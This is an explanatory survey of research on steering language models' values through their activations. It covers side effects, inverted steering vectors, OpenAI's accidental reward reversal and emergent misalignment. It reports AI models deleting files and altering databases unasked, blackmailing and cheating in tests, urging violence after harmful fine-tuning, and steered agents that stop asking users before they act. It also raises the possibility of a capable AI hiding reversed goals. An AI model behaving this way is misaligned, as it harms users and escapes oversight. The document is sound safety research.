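Steering that adds the same vector αv to every activation changes the model's answers about astronomy as well as loyalty. *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced ConVA, a method that edits activations only where necessary.

When Jin and colleagues simply asked GPT-4o for texts about valuing security, many concerned digital or financial security, while the contrasting texts hardly mentioned those subjects. A direction built from these texts would partly represent computers and money. They therefore had GPT-4o rewrite each example to express the opposite value while keeping the situation and wording as similar as possible. They found that 100 such pairs were enough for each of Schwartz's ten basic values.

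They trained a probe on the pairs to estimate the probability p that an activation expresses the value. At each layer where the probe was accurate, except the last five, ConVA adds εv to the activation, where ε is the smallest amount that raises p to a chosen threshold. If the threshold corresponds to a reading of 3, ConVA adds v to an activation with a reading of 2, 4v to one with a reading of −1, and nothing to one with a reading of 5. A separate classifier, the gate, first checks whether the user's message is related to the value. If it isn't, ConVA doesn't change the activations.

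The gate made a large difference when the researchers tested Llama-2-7b-chat on four subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many fields. The model scored 0.476 without steering. With ConVA but no gate, it scored 0.272, hardly better than the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options. With the gate, it scored 0.455.

With ConVA, the model also expressed the intended values more reliably than with simpler methods. Three people judged its answers successful 79% to 87% of the time, compared with 47% to 52% for adding a difference of averages and 30% to 43% for asking in the prompt. Adding the difference of averages sometimes damaged the model's spelling. For example, an answer steered towards tradition recommended celebrating "traditional holays". ConVA worked about as well when the prompt told the model to play someone who opposed the value, so an edit like this can override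 a user's instructions.

ConVA depends on an accurate probe and gate. If the gate doesn't detect that a situation involves the value, ConVA won't correct the model there. If the probe has learned a distorted version of the value, ConVA will make the smallest edit that satisfies that version. All the tests of success measured the model's answers to questions about what someone should do, not what the model would work towards.

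### Side effects

In this research, an edit usually counts as precise if it strongly affects its target and leaves a list of other measurements nearly unchanged. How much that shows depends on what is on the list, which for ConVA was fluency and four exam subjects. The damage can also be uneven within a single exam. When *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) steered Qwen3-8B towards Chinese social values, the model's MMLU score fell most in the humanities, possibly because those questions are closer to the values being edited.

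Two of the researchers who developed preventative steering had recommended it because it preserved MMLU scores. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested whether it also preserved safety in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They trained three models on data that would make them sycophantic or prone to hallucination, while adding different amounts of the matching persona vector. MMLU scores changed by at most 2.1 percentage points within any series of tests, and the models' text stayed coherent.

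But the models' willingness to comply with harmful requests changed a lot. At the highest strength, the hallucination vector cut compliance on one safety test from 72.3% to 4.4% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 61.0% to 22.0% in Llama-3.1-8B. The vector had much less effect on hallucination itself, which stayed at 70% or more in every model. Training on the hallucination data seems to have weakened the models' refusals, so the vector may have lowered compliance mostly by undoing that damage.

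The sycophancy vector had smaller and less consistent effects. In Qwen2.5-14B, compliance started and ended at 48% on one safety test but rose from 42% to 59% on another. A developer who ran only the first test would have concluded that the edit was harmless. Tang and colleagues trained each model only once at each strength, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) scored three models on a much longer list of 67 behaviours, such as conciseness, refusal and admitting uncertainty, while steering with about 50 of them in turn. Between 33% and 50% of the possible side effects were real, or roughly 22 to 33 for each behaviour they steered. The typical side effect was a modest 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. Steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points.

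In real models, the overlap between two directions is a poor predictor of side effects, despite what the two-number example suggests. The best measure of overlap explained at most 23% of the variation. One reason is that overlap is symmetric, while side effects often aren't. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Overlap with a model's refusal direction was no better at predicting whether an edit would weaken refusals.

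Overlap ignores what later layers do to an edit. Ong and colleagues used ordinary text to estimate a matrix W that predicts a later layer's activations from those at the edited layer. They then calculated

predicted side effect = (Wv) · r

where r is the probe for the other behaviour at the later layer. For the side effects that the formula predicted to be largest, it was right about whether the behaviour would increase or decrease 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. A developer could use this to decide what to check before making an edit, although a method that is wrong about a quarter of the time can't replace the check.

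Abootorabi and colleagues' transfer test showed that when steering one human value changes others, the changes tend to be more orderly with some steering methods than with others. In agents, which act as well as talk, steering different traits can produce mostly the same change. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes steering directions for five traits, all of which mainly made the agent more autonomous. The direction for persistence changed autonomy by 1.29 standard deviations and persistence by only 0.52. Steering with the autonomy direction cut questions to the user from 78% of the agent's tool calls to 5% and raised code execution from 0% to 48%.

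Prompting a model is an alternative to steering it. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two versions of Google's Gemma 2, using up to 500 concepts and 15 measures. Side effects generally grew with the strength of the edit. No steering method produced more of the intended concept than a well-written prompt without also causing more side effects. The table gives some results for the smaller model, scored by another model on scales from 0 to 2. "Relevance lost" is how much less the answers addressed the question.

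| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Relevance lost in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Adding a difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| A-PSR, a learned direction whose strength varies by token | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| LoRA, a small trained addition to the weights | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Fine-tuning, further training of the weights | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

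Changing the weights gave mixed results. LoRA strengthened the concept more than three times as much as the difference of averages did, for a similar loss of relevance. Fine-tuning lost more relevance than any other method in the table, though the researchers tested it on fewer concepts. The last column shows results for questions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, using directions that came from English examples. With the difference of averages, the concept came through about as strongly as in English, but the loss of relevance more than doubled. An edit that seems to do little damage in testing can therefore still take effect on untested kinds of input and do more damage there.

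Unlike an edit, a prompt doesn't offer continuous control over a value's strength, and a system with hidden aims might ignore the prompt.

### Changing goals and changing answers

To repair a near miss, an edit would have to change what the system tries to achieve. If it only changed what the system said, the developer could end up with an AI that gave kinder answers while pursuing inverted goals.

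Some edits do change decisions. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, built a direction for altruism and used it to steer Qwen2.5-7B in games with money. In the dictator game, one player receives $100 and decides how much to give to another. The model gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with it. When explaining its decisions, the steered model also talked more about kindness and less about utility.

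Steering didn't always change the model's words and choices together. In a game where players could apologize with money, strong steering towards altruism tripled the altruism ratings another model gave the answers, but raised the payments by only half. In another game, the model had to decide how much money to entrust to someone who had betrayed it before. The more the researchers steered it towards forgiveness, the less it sent, often a cautious $30 or so. But it also wrote more about rebuilding confidence, so a judge who read only the explanations would have thought the edit was working.

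Subtracting the altruism direction didn't reliably make the model selfish. Mild subtraction slightly reduced what it gave, but stronger subtraction increased its offers in two of the games. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may have its own direction rather than being the reverse of altruism. If so, a negative reading, like the −2 for hostility in the worked example, wouldn't necessarily mean that the model now represents the opposite.

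An edit may change a model's decision without changing its goal. Changing the destination in a driver's satnav changes every later turn, including turns around roadworks that nobody foresaw, while grabbing the steering wheel changes only one. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested which of these an edit resembles, but they used simple tasks instead of values.

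Researchers trained a model to follow a sequence of moves and write down its current position after each one. Part of the position was a hidden bit, 0 or 1, that depended on the order of the moves. The researchers flipped this bit inside the model while leaving the written text unchanged. In two versions of the task, the model then calculated its next position from the altered one 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for edits of similar complexity elsewhere in its activations. When the researchers also changed the next move, the model's answer changed to match, which indicates that the edit had changed a value the model was using in its calculation.

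Ordinary steering gave different results. The researchers used averaged directions to make one model translate from English to Spanish and another put verbs into the past tense. The edits worked only when they were much larger than the natural change in activations when the model saw proper examples of the task, 26 times as large in the first model and 77 times in the second. Edits of the natural size did almost nothing, as did copying in the activation that the model produced at that layer when it did the task properly. When the researchers subtracted the direction again a few layers later, its effect disappeared, so the edit hadn't set off a lasting change in what the model was doing.

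These results come from one task and one layer in each model, and the natural state may be spread over several layers. Steering with "calm" or "altruism" may work differently. Still, the results show that a large, reliable change in a model's answers can come from an activation unlike any the model would normally produce. Such a change is therefore weaker evidence about how the model represents its goals.

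None of these studies applied the equivalent of the hidden-bit test to a value. Researchers could do so by changing an agent's concern for patients once, early in a long task such as running a hospital's waiting list, and then no longer steering it. Later they would change the situation, for instance by closing a ward, so that a caring manager and an indifferent one would both need new plans, and those plans would differ. If the agent's new plan followed the edited value, the edit would have changed something much closer to a goal.

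## Values reversed by accident

SignFlip, the AI that maximizes −V, is hypothetical. But an OpenAI team accidentally trained a language model on a reversed reward, and the model learned to write the kind of text people had rated worst.

### The reversed reward at OpenAI

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, wanted GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. They showed paid raters a passage with four possible continuations and asked them to pick the best. They used these choices to train a reward model, r, to give high scores to the kind of text raters preferred. GPT-2 then wrote two million short continuations, and training made it more likely to write the kind that scored well.

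A model trained on r alone tends to stop writing English, because some strings of nonsense happen to get high scores. In one run without a safeguard, GPT-2 wrote things like "easily easily easily". The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

R = r − β log(π/ρ)

Here π is the probability the model in training assigns to a continuation, ρ is the probability the original model assigns to it, and β scales the penalty. A continuation that the original model would almost never write gets a large penalty if the model in training writes it often.

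A code reorganization introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. Reversing the whole of R would normally produce gibberish, because it also reverses the penalty and so gives the model a bonus for drifting. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. The two flips cancelled out, so the penalty worked as intended while r was reversed. The invented scores below illustrate the difference. Training pushes the model towards whatever scores highest in the column.

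| Continuation | r | Penalty | Intended reward | Everything reversed | After the bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Sexually explicit | −4 | 1 | −5 | 5 | 3 |
| Gibberish | −1 | 20 | −21 | 21 | −19 |

Ziegler and colleagues had asked raters to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative, even when its sentiment was positive. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when continuing an innocent passage. They call the result "maximally bad output". The rule against explicit text had made the reward model more accurate, which made the reversed model worse, just as a better V makes SignFlip worse.

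The researchers were asleep while the model trained, so they found the problem only after training had finished. They suggest something like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker halt the assembly line, so that any rater could stop a training run that was going wrong. Raters would have noticed the problem in the version of the method where they rated new text throughout training, but not in the version where they rated only text from the original model.

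The reward model was sound, but the code that connected it to the training was faulty. An auditor who looked inside the reward model could have found a good representation of what people dislike, but anyone who read a few of the language model's continuations would have caught the error at once.

This was a small model that wrote roughly one sentence at a time, and it harmed nobody. But it shows that an ordinary programming mistake can reverse what a system aims for and leave its skill intact. Such reversals can happen without interpretability, although steering adds another sign that developers can get wrong.

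### Inverted steering vectors

*Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) reports "inverted steering vectors", directions that detect a concept very well but reliably suppress it when added to a model's activations. This contradicts what researchers often assume, that a direction which detects a concept will also strengthen it.

They looked for them in attention heads, the components of each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each head, they computed the usual difference of averages from its output.

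They measured how well a direction detects its concept with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen text without it. Suppose three texts about getting rich have readings of 5, 4 and 2, and three about other things have readings of 3, 1 and 0. There are nine ways to pair a text from each group, and the text about getting rich has the higher reading in eight of them, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

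They then steered the model with each direction at many strengths, α, and scored how strongly its answers showed the concept. They ignored strengths that broke the model, for instance by making it give the same option for more than 80% of the questions. The inverted-effect score is

(highest average concept score with α ≤ 0) − (lowest average concept score with α ≥ 0)

If subtracting a wealth-seeking direction raised the model's wealth-seeking score to 0.8 and adding the direction lowered the score to 0.3, the inverted-effect score would be 0.5. Torop and colleagues also checked whether the effect was steady by computing the rank correlation between steering strength and concept score. A correlation of −1 means every increase in strength lowered the concept score.

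They tested Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B on five concepts:

- corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction
- wealth-seeking
- myopia, or preferring rewards now to larger ones later
- refusal of requests
- truthfulness

In one of Qwen's heads, the wealth-seeking direction had an AUC of 0.97, an inverted-effect score of 0.5 and a correlation of −1. A developer who judged this direction by its AUC would have thought it excellent, but adding or subtracting it would have had the opposite of the intended effect. For example, subtracting it to make the model less greedy would have made the model greedier.

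A thermostat behaves similarly. Its reading is higher in warm rooms, so it detects warmth. But if somebody holds a candle under it, the reading goes up, the heating switches off and the room gets colder. The example shows how raising a good detector's reading can reduce the thing it detects, though the experiments don't establish that attention heads work like thermostats.

For each of the 15 combinations of model and concept, Torop and colleagues kept only the heads whose directions detected the concept well (an AUC of at least 0.85, or 0.8 for truthfulness). Among the heads with a reasonably steady reversed effect, they took the three with the highest inverted-effect scores from each combination, for 45 examples in total. They picked the examples using one set of questions and measured the effects again on another, so the effects aren't just chance results from the first set.

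This procedure proves that inverted vectors exist in all three models and for all five concepts, but it doesn't show how common they are. It would have produced 45 examples whether inverted vectors made up half of the good detectors or one in a hundred.

### The spoof score

Steering every head at dozens of strengths and scoring the model's answers takes a lot of computation, especially when the answers are long. Torop and colleagues found a test that takes less. Adding a direction to a head's output makes the concept appear present at that head, which they call spoofing. The test checks whether later heads also respond as if the concept were present, or as if it were absent.

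They steer one head while the model reads a question and watch every later head that is good at detecting the same concept. For each of these, they calculate

κ = (average change in the later head's reading) ÷ (standard deviation of that reading across questions)

Dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how much the reading normally varies, puts all the heads on the same scale. Repeating this at several steering strengths gives the slope of κ against α for each head. The spoof score is the average slope over all later heads.

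Suppose there are two later heads, and κ falls by 0.3 per unit of steering in one and by 0.1 in the other. The spoof score is then −0.2. The steered head looks as if it had detected more of the concept, but the later heads respond as if there were less of it, so the vector is probably inverted.

The researchers compared the 45 inverted vectors with 45 regular ones, chosen in the same way for the strength of their normal effect. The spoof score separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.91. When the researchers called every vector with a negative score inverted and the rest regular, they were right about 81% of the 90 vectors. The AUC rose to 0.99 for the 36 vectors with the strongest and steadiest effects.

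The model doesn't have to write anything during this test. For one concept in Gemma, the test took about 3 seconds at each strength, while generating a full set of long answers took nearly 3 minutes. Torop and colleagues treat the spoof score as a symptom of inversion, not an explanation of it.

They also tried to use it to improve a well-known steering method, inference-time intervention. This method steers the heads that detect a concept best, all with the same sign, so any inverted heads among them work against the rest. The researchers reversed the sign for each head with a negative spoof score and tuned both versions separately. They ran 30 comparisons, strengthening and weakening each concept in each model. Reversing the signs helped in 27, by 0.9% to 138%. The three exceptions were all in Qwen.

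For example, Gemma answered 71% of the test questions truthfully without steering. Steering it towards truthfulness with the ordinary method left the figure at 71%. When the same method was used to steer it away from truthfulness, the figure rose to 75%, though that small rise could be chance. With the corrected signs, steering towards truthfulness gave 82% and steering away from it gave 65%.

The improvements suggest that inverted vectors are common enough to matter among the heads this method selects. But the evidence is indirect, because the spoof score sometimes picks the wrong sign and the researchers didn't test each selected head separately.

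Inverted vectors also complicate the steering test for a model's values. Suppose an auditor adds a direction for compassion and the model becomes less kind. The model might have an inverted value, or its value might be normal and the auditor's vector inverted. In principle, the later heads could help distinguish these cases. If their compassion readings fall, the vector is probably inverted. If their readings rise and the model still becomes less kind, the auditor has better reason to suspect that the model's value is inverted. Nobody in these studies tried this on a model with a known inverted value.

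### Wrong signs across whole layers

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, found wrong signs in directions built from the activations of whole layers. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on positive sentiment, honest disagreement with users' misconceptions, respectful language and refusal of harmful requests. On three of the four tasks, the direction computed in the usual way, as a difference of average activations, had the wrong sign at most layers.

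The researchers also looked for the part of a steering vector that does the most damage. A small change to the vector usually makes little difference to what the model writes. But in a few directions, which they call sharp, even a tiny change has a large effect that varies unpredictably between inputs. The sharp part typically made up only 1% to 5% of a vector's squared length. Steering with that part alone worked against the intended behaviour in all 36 combinations of model, task and layer.

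Their correction is to subtract the sharp part:

v(cleaned) = v − v(sharp)

If the sharp part makes up 4% of the squared length, the cleaned vector is 98% (√0.96) as long as the original and points in almost the same direction. Even so, the cleaned vector worked better than the original in all 25 comparisons using longer text. Azizi and colleagues test whether a whole vector is backwards by looking at the opposite extreme, the directions in which the model's response is weak but consistent.

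The paper's figures on wrong signs may overstate the problem for a careful developer. Each vector came from only 20 pairs of examples, and other research has found that vectors built from so few examples vary a great deal. The paper tested the sign using only the first token of the model's answer. A developer who tried several layers and kept the one that worked best would discard most of the reversed vectors without learning why they had failed.

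### Inputs that respond backwards

A steering vector that has the right effect on average can still have the opposite effect on particular inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, call such inputs anti-steerable. They gave two models multiple-choice questions from 40 datasets, most of which tested for a trait or opinion. For each question, they measured the model's preference for the answer that showed the trait:

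preference = logit(answer with the trait) − logit(answer without it)

A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. Tan and colleagues measured the preference at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. Steering works as intended on a question if the line slopes upwards, and has the opposite effect if it slopes downwards.

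In several datasets, the vectors had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions. This was partly due to the question format. The datasets were balanced so that the answer showing the trait was A as often as B, but some vectors still worked better when it was A, and others when it was B. A vector that seems to control corrigibility may therefore partly control a preference for the letter B.

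Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, repeated the measurement on 36 datasets with Llama 2 7B, an older model from Meta. Steering moved the preference the wrong way for about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst. They tried seven ways of writing the prompts used to build the vectors, and none was clearly better than the others.

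These figures include every shift in the wrong direction, even those too small to change the model's answer, so steering may have done real harm on a much smaller share of questions.

Braun and colleagues found fewer backward responses when the pairs of examples used to make a vector agreed with one another. Suppose a vector is the average of the activation differences from only two pairs, (5, 1) and (−3, 1). The vector is then (1, 1). The first pair largely agrees with it, but the second points partly the other way, since its dot product with the vector is (−3 × 1) + (1 × 1) = −2. Questions that resemble the second pair may well respond backwards. Braun and colleagues also found fewer backward responses when the vector was a good detector, meaning that it clearly separated activations with the trait from those without it.

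Torop and colleagues found inverted vectors among the best detectors, so good detection doesn't rule out inversion. An inverted vector has the wrong effect on average, so a developer can fix it by reversing its sign. But reversing a vector that works on 667 of 1,000 inputs and backfires on the other 333 would probably make things worse, because it would then backfire on the 667.

Steering more often may not help either. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), researchers tried to steer a model towards correct reasoning on 512 arithmetic problems. Steering at several points in the model's reasoning changed more answers, but it mainly increased the number of problems on which the model did worse.

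A steering vector that has the opposite effect on some inputs is in some ways a more worrying source of near-miss values than a fully inverted one. A vector meant to strengthen compassion might do so in most conversations but weaken it in a few. The average effect would look good, so a developer who checked only the average would release the model.

### Positive emotions and destructive actions

A vector can also do what its label suggests and still move the model's behaviour in the wrong direction. Anthropic found this when it investigated why Claude Mythos Preview sometimes took destructive actions during coding work. For example, the model had deleted files without being asked, overwritten another programmer's work, and changed a live database when the user had only asked a question about it.

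As in their study of training, the researchers cut real sessions off just before the destructive action and had the model continue. This time they steered it with different directions and compared how often it acted destructively. They used an earlier version of the model, where the problem was worse than in the final version.

Steering with positive emotions such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" made destructive actions more common. Steering with negative emotions such as frustration and paranoia, or with the traits "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical", made them less common.

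The model's written reasoning suggests why. It was less likely to do something destructive if it reasoned first, apparently because it then identified the risks. Positive emotions made it reason less often, while negative emotions and the careful traits made it reason more often. Anthropic compares this to the way people in a bad mood tend to brood and feel less able to act. The effect doesn't seem to come only from steering. In sessions without steering, readings for positive emotions were higher than usual just before destructive actions, and those for negative emotions and careful traits were lower.

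By contrast, adding "calm" to Claude Sonnet 4.5 reduced blackmail and cheating, though both the model and the situations were different. The blackmail test put the model under threat, and calm may have made it less desperate. In the coding sessions, the danger was acting without thinking, which a relaxed state may have encouraged. A developer who had read only the Sonnet results might have made Mythos Preview calmer to improve safety and caused it to delete more files.

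The same difference affects monitoring. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Anthropic has proposed monitoring emotion readings so that a spike in desperation or panic would alert people before a model did something harmful. An alarm set for panic could have caught the blackmail, but it would probably have missed the destructive coding actions, which tended to follow unusually positive readings.

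The model was still trying to finish the user's task, so this was not a case of reversed values. The developer had expected a more peaceful model to be safer, but it was less safe.

### Checks that would catch a reversed sign

All of these errors are easy to detect with the right measurement. For each one, the table lists a check that should catch it before release and a tempting check that would miss it.

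| Error | Check that should catch it | Check that would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed training reward | Compare the final reward for one plainly good and one plainly bad text, and read samples during training | Testing the reward model alone |
| Inverted steering vector | Steer both ways at several strengths and measure behaviour | Measuring how well the vector detects the concept |
| Inputs that respond backwards | Look at the effect on each input, in varied prompts | Looking at the average effect |
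| Right emotion, wrong result | Count harmful actions in realistic tasks | Checking that the model sounds calmer |

Checking whether the training reward is reversed takes a few minutes. In the OpenAI case, the researchers could have run a cheerful continuation and an explicit one through the complete training code and seen that the explicit one received the higher reward. The test has to cover the complete code because each piece can look correct by itself.

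The spoof score is a useful first screen for steering vectors when there are hundreds of heads to check. But it gave the wrong sign for about one vector in five in the test, so it can't replace measuring the model's behavior.

A developer who finds a wrong sign and reverses it should test the vector again, because reversing the sign doesn't always reverse the effect. *Automated Neuron Labelling Enables Generative Steering and Interpretability in Protein Language Models* (Banerjee, Martinez et al., 2025) showed this with models that generate protein sequences instead of text. The researchers found neurons associated with high and low values of several properties and pushed them the opposite way. This completely reversed the effect on a measure of how strongly a protein repels water, but had no clear effect on a measure of instability. For molecular weight, reversing the "low" neurons made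 the proteins heavier, as expected, but so did reversing the "high" neurons.

Backward inputs are the hardest to rule out because no test can include every input. A check that runs while the model is in use could help. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) introduces a classifier that compares the model's activations with and without steering as it writes its first few tokens, and predicts whether the steering will succeed. If the classifier predicts failure, the developer could switch the steering off for that answer. Its most common mistake was to predict that steering would be too weak when it worked, which happened in 20% to 37% of the successful cases. For safety, this mistake is fairly tolerable if the model is harmless without steering, but worse if the steering is holding back something dangerous.

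### Errors that appear after deployment

An error as crude as the one in GPT-2 probably wouldn't survive to the release of an advanced AI, because somebody would read the model's output. Many accidental sign flips would also break the system, as a full reversal of OpenAI's reward would have done, rather than give it near-miss values. The errors most likely to get past a careful developer are therefore those that arise after her checks.

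An AI system that keeps learning while people use it could have its values reversed by accident. For example, a customer-service AI might learn from a database in which 1 means that a complaint was resolved and 0 means that it wasn't. If a programmer changes the database so that 1 means "still open" and forgets to update the code that trains the AI, the AI will get better at leaving complaints unresolved. It would have passed every test before release, because the error was introduced later.

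Steering creates a similar weak point. Suppose a company steers its model with code that adds αv, where v is a hostility direction and α is set to −4, which makes the model friendlier. Later, an engineer rewrites the code to subtract αv but leaves α at −4. The code now adds 4v, and the model becomes more hostile. This is a small example of interpretability making an inversion easier to cause, because a company that had never found the hostility direction couldn't make this mistake.

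A model update can have the same result without any mistake in the code, since a feature's effect can change during training, as it did in Mythos Preview. New kinds of input are also a risk. Tan and colleagues found that steering vectors generally worked less well on prompts that differed from those used to build them. The vectors carried over best to prompts under which the model already behaved similarly, but developers mostly want steering for behaviour that a model doesn't normally show.

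Developers can guard against this by repeating the checks after every change to the model, its code or its data, and by running a small set of test questions continuously. If a compassionate answer starts scoring lower than a cruel one, the software can stop the system automatically, even while the researchers are asleep, as they were in 2019. But the questions have to cover the kind of behaviour that went wrong, and the test must not rely on the same faulty database or setting, or the reversed answers will look correct.

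How far anyone can trust the results also depends on when the reversal happens. A system whose goals are reversed early in training is probably too weak to understand that its makers would object, so it will misbehave openly, as GPT-2 did. A system whose goals are reversed after it has become highly capable might hide the change and prevent anyone from correcting the sign. Even if it hides nothing, it could do harm before anyone discovers the error, if it acts quickly and its actions are hard to undo. Designs that make a reversed sign harmless would be especially valuable in these cases, since they don't rely on anyone noticing the error in time.

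## Values reversed on purpose

Someone who wants a model to work against its intended values doesn't have to know how the model represents those values. They can tell it to behave badly, or train it on examples of bad behaviour. How much interpretability helps them depends on how well these cruder methods already work.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering programming requests with insecure code. The model also began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and argued for eradicating humanity. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow bad task makes a model behave worse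 in general.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect after training models on wrong advice in eight subjects, from health to car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for ways to make money quickly with ideas that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice had no such effect. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice, so someone skimming the training data for alarming content could easily miss the problem.

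Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had the same result. A reward is only a number, so it carries much less information than a written example. The OpenAI researchers therefore suspect that the model already had some representation of bad conduct, and that training only had to strengthen it.

Some models are much more susceptible than others. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) on 13 datasets that cause emergent misalignment. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, on subjects outside the training data. They report each change as a share of the room the model had to get worse:

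shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives people in 20% of its answers before training and 60% afterwards, the shift is 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 0.5. The average shift across behaviours and datasets was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen3.8's shift may be so small because the training method reached only part of its unusual architecture. Gemma-4 and Qwen3.8 are the newest of the eight models, which is mildly encouraging, but the other six show no consistent trend with age.

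### The toxic persona

Wang and colleagues looked inside GPT-4o for what connected insecure code and bank robbery, two seemingly unrelated subjects. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find those that became more active after the harmful training. They then steered the model with the most promising ones and kept the ten that most affected its behavior.

The strongest feature, named "toxic persona", normally responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters and to role-play jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training by asking it to play a role). Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting it from misaligned versions of the model suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other nine features related to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

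According to the researchers, GPT-4o learned many characters from its original training text, including some villains. Further training can easily make wrong answers more likely by strengthening a villain, but this also strengthens the villain's other habits. Similarly, an actor playing a mechanic who cheats customers might also play him as rude to his wife, though the script never mentions her.

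The feature's activity also works as a warning of misalignment. It separated every misaligned model in the study from the aligned ones, and it rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, a level at which the usual test of the model's answers still found no misalignment.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared steering with training in four open-weight models. Each model answered eight open-ended questions 30 times each, and another model judged the answers. The table shows the highest share of misaligned answers from strengthening a single feature, and the range of results from training on bad medical, legal or security advice.

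| Model | Best single feature | Training on bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 62.1% | 25.4–35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 35.0% | 16.7–27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.6% | 22.9–27.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 16.3% | 20.7–26.7% |

Steering had a larger effect than training in the two Gemma models, about the same effect in Llama, and a smaller effect in Qwen. The Gemma 3 feature activates on attempts to turn the assistant into an "evil" version of itself. When steered with this feature, the model proposed cruel plans in cynical language, though it sometimes added that they were hypothetical.

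These are the best results from 126 features the researchers hand-picked as likely candidates. Only about a fifth of those caused any misalignment, and randomly picked features almost never did.

Steering also reduced misalignment. In a Llama model trained on bad medical advice, strengthening a feature related to the assistant's role cut misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7%. But the features that caused the most misalignment weren't always good at removing it. The strongest ones in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to repair misaligned versions of those models across all three subjects, so someone who can misalign a model may not know how to repair it.

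### One direction or several

Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) proposed that emergent misalignment looks much the same inside a model whatever caused it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence from Soligo's team. For each misaligned model, the team computed a direction from differences between average activations. Models trained on different bad data had very similar directions, mostly with cosine similarities above 0.8. Adding such a direction could make a model misaligned, and removing it could make a misaligned model behave better. If this held in every case, anyone with access to a model's internals could use a single direction to make it behave better or worse.

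Li and colleagues dispute that models learn similar directions regardless of their training data. They found similar directions in models trained on bad advice, but not when one of the models was trained on insecure code. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions from bad medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, while those from bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04.

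They then tried to repair the medical model. Removing its own direction cut misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised them to 15.3%, even though the two directions were almost at right angles and simple geometry would predict little effect. Overlap between directions was also a poor guide to side effects in Ong and colleagues' study. A developer who used a published "misalignment direction" to fix a different fault could more than triple the rate of misaligned answers.

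Emergent misalignment spreads far beyond the training data, but it also weakens with distance from that data. Li and colleagues measured how close 822 questions lay to the bad training examples in the original model's activations, before any harmful training. The further away a question was, the less evil the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset.

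### An Emergent Mirage

Wang and colleagues used only about 120 examples of secure code to remove nearly all of the misalignment from a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) questions how far such results can be trusted.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe financial advice, then on the risky advice again. In the first version of the experiment, the model recovered after about 40 safe examples and stayed well behaved through the second round of risky training, so the safe examples seemed to have protected it. But the safe answers happened to be much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the second round made the model misaligned again.

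Rao and colleagues also looked for a sudden change in the trained weights that earlier work had linked to the start of misalignment. They saw spikes, but these didn't reliably coincide with changes in the model's behavior.

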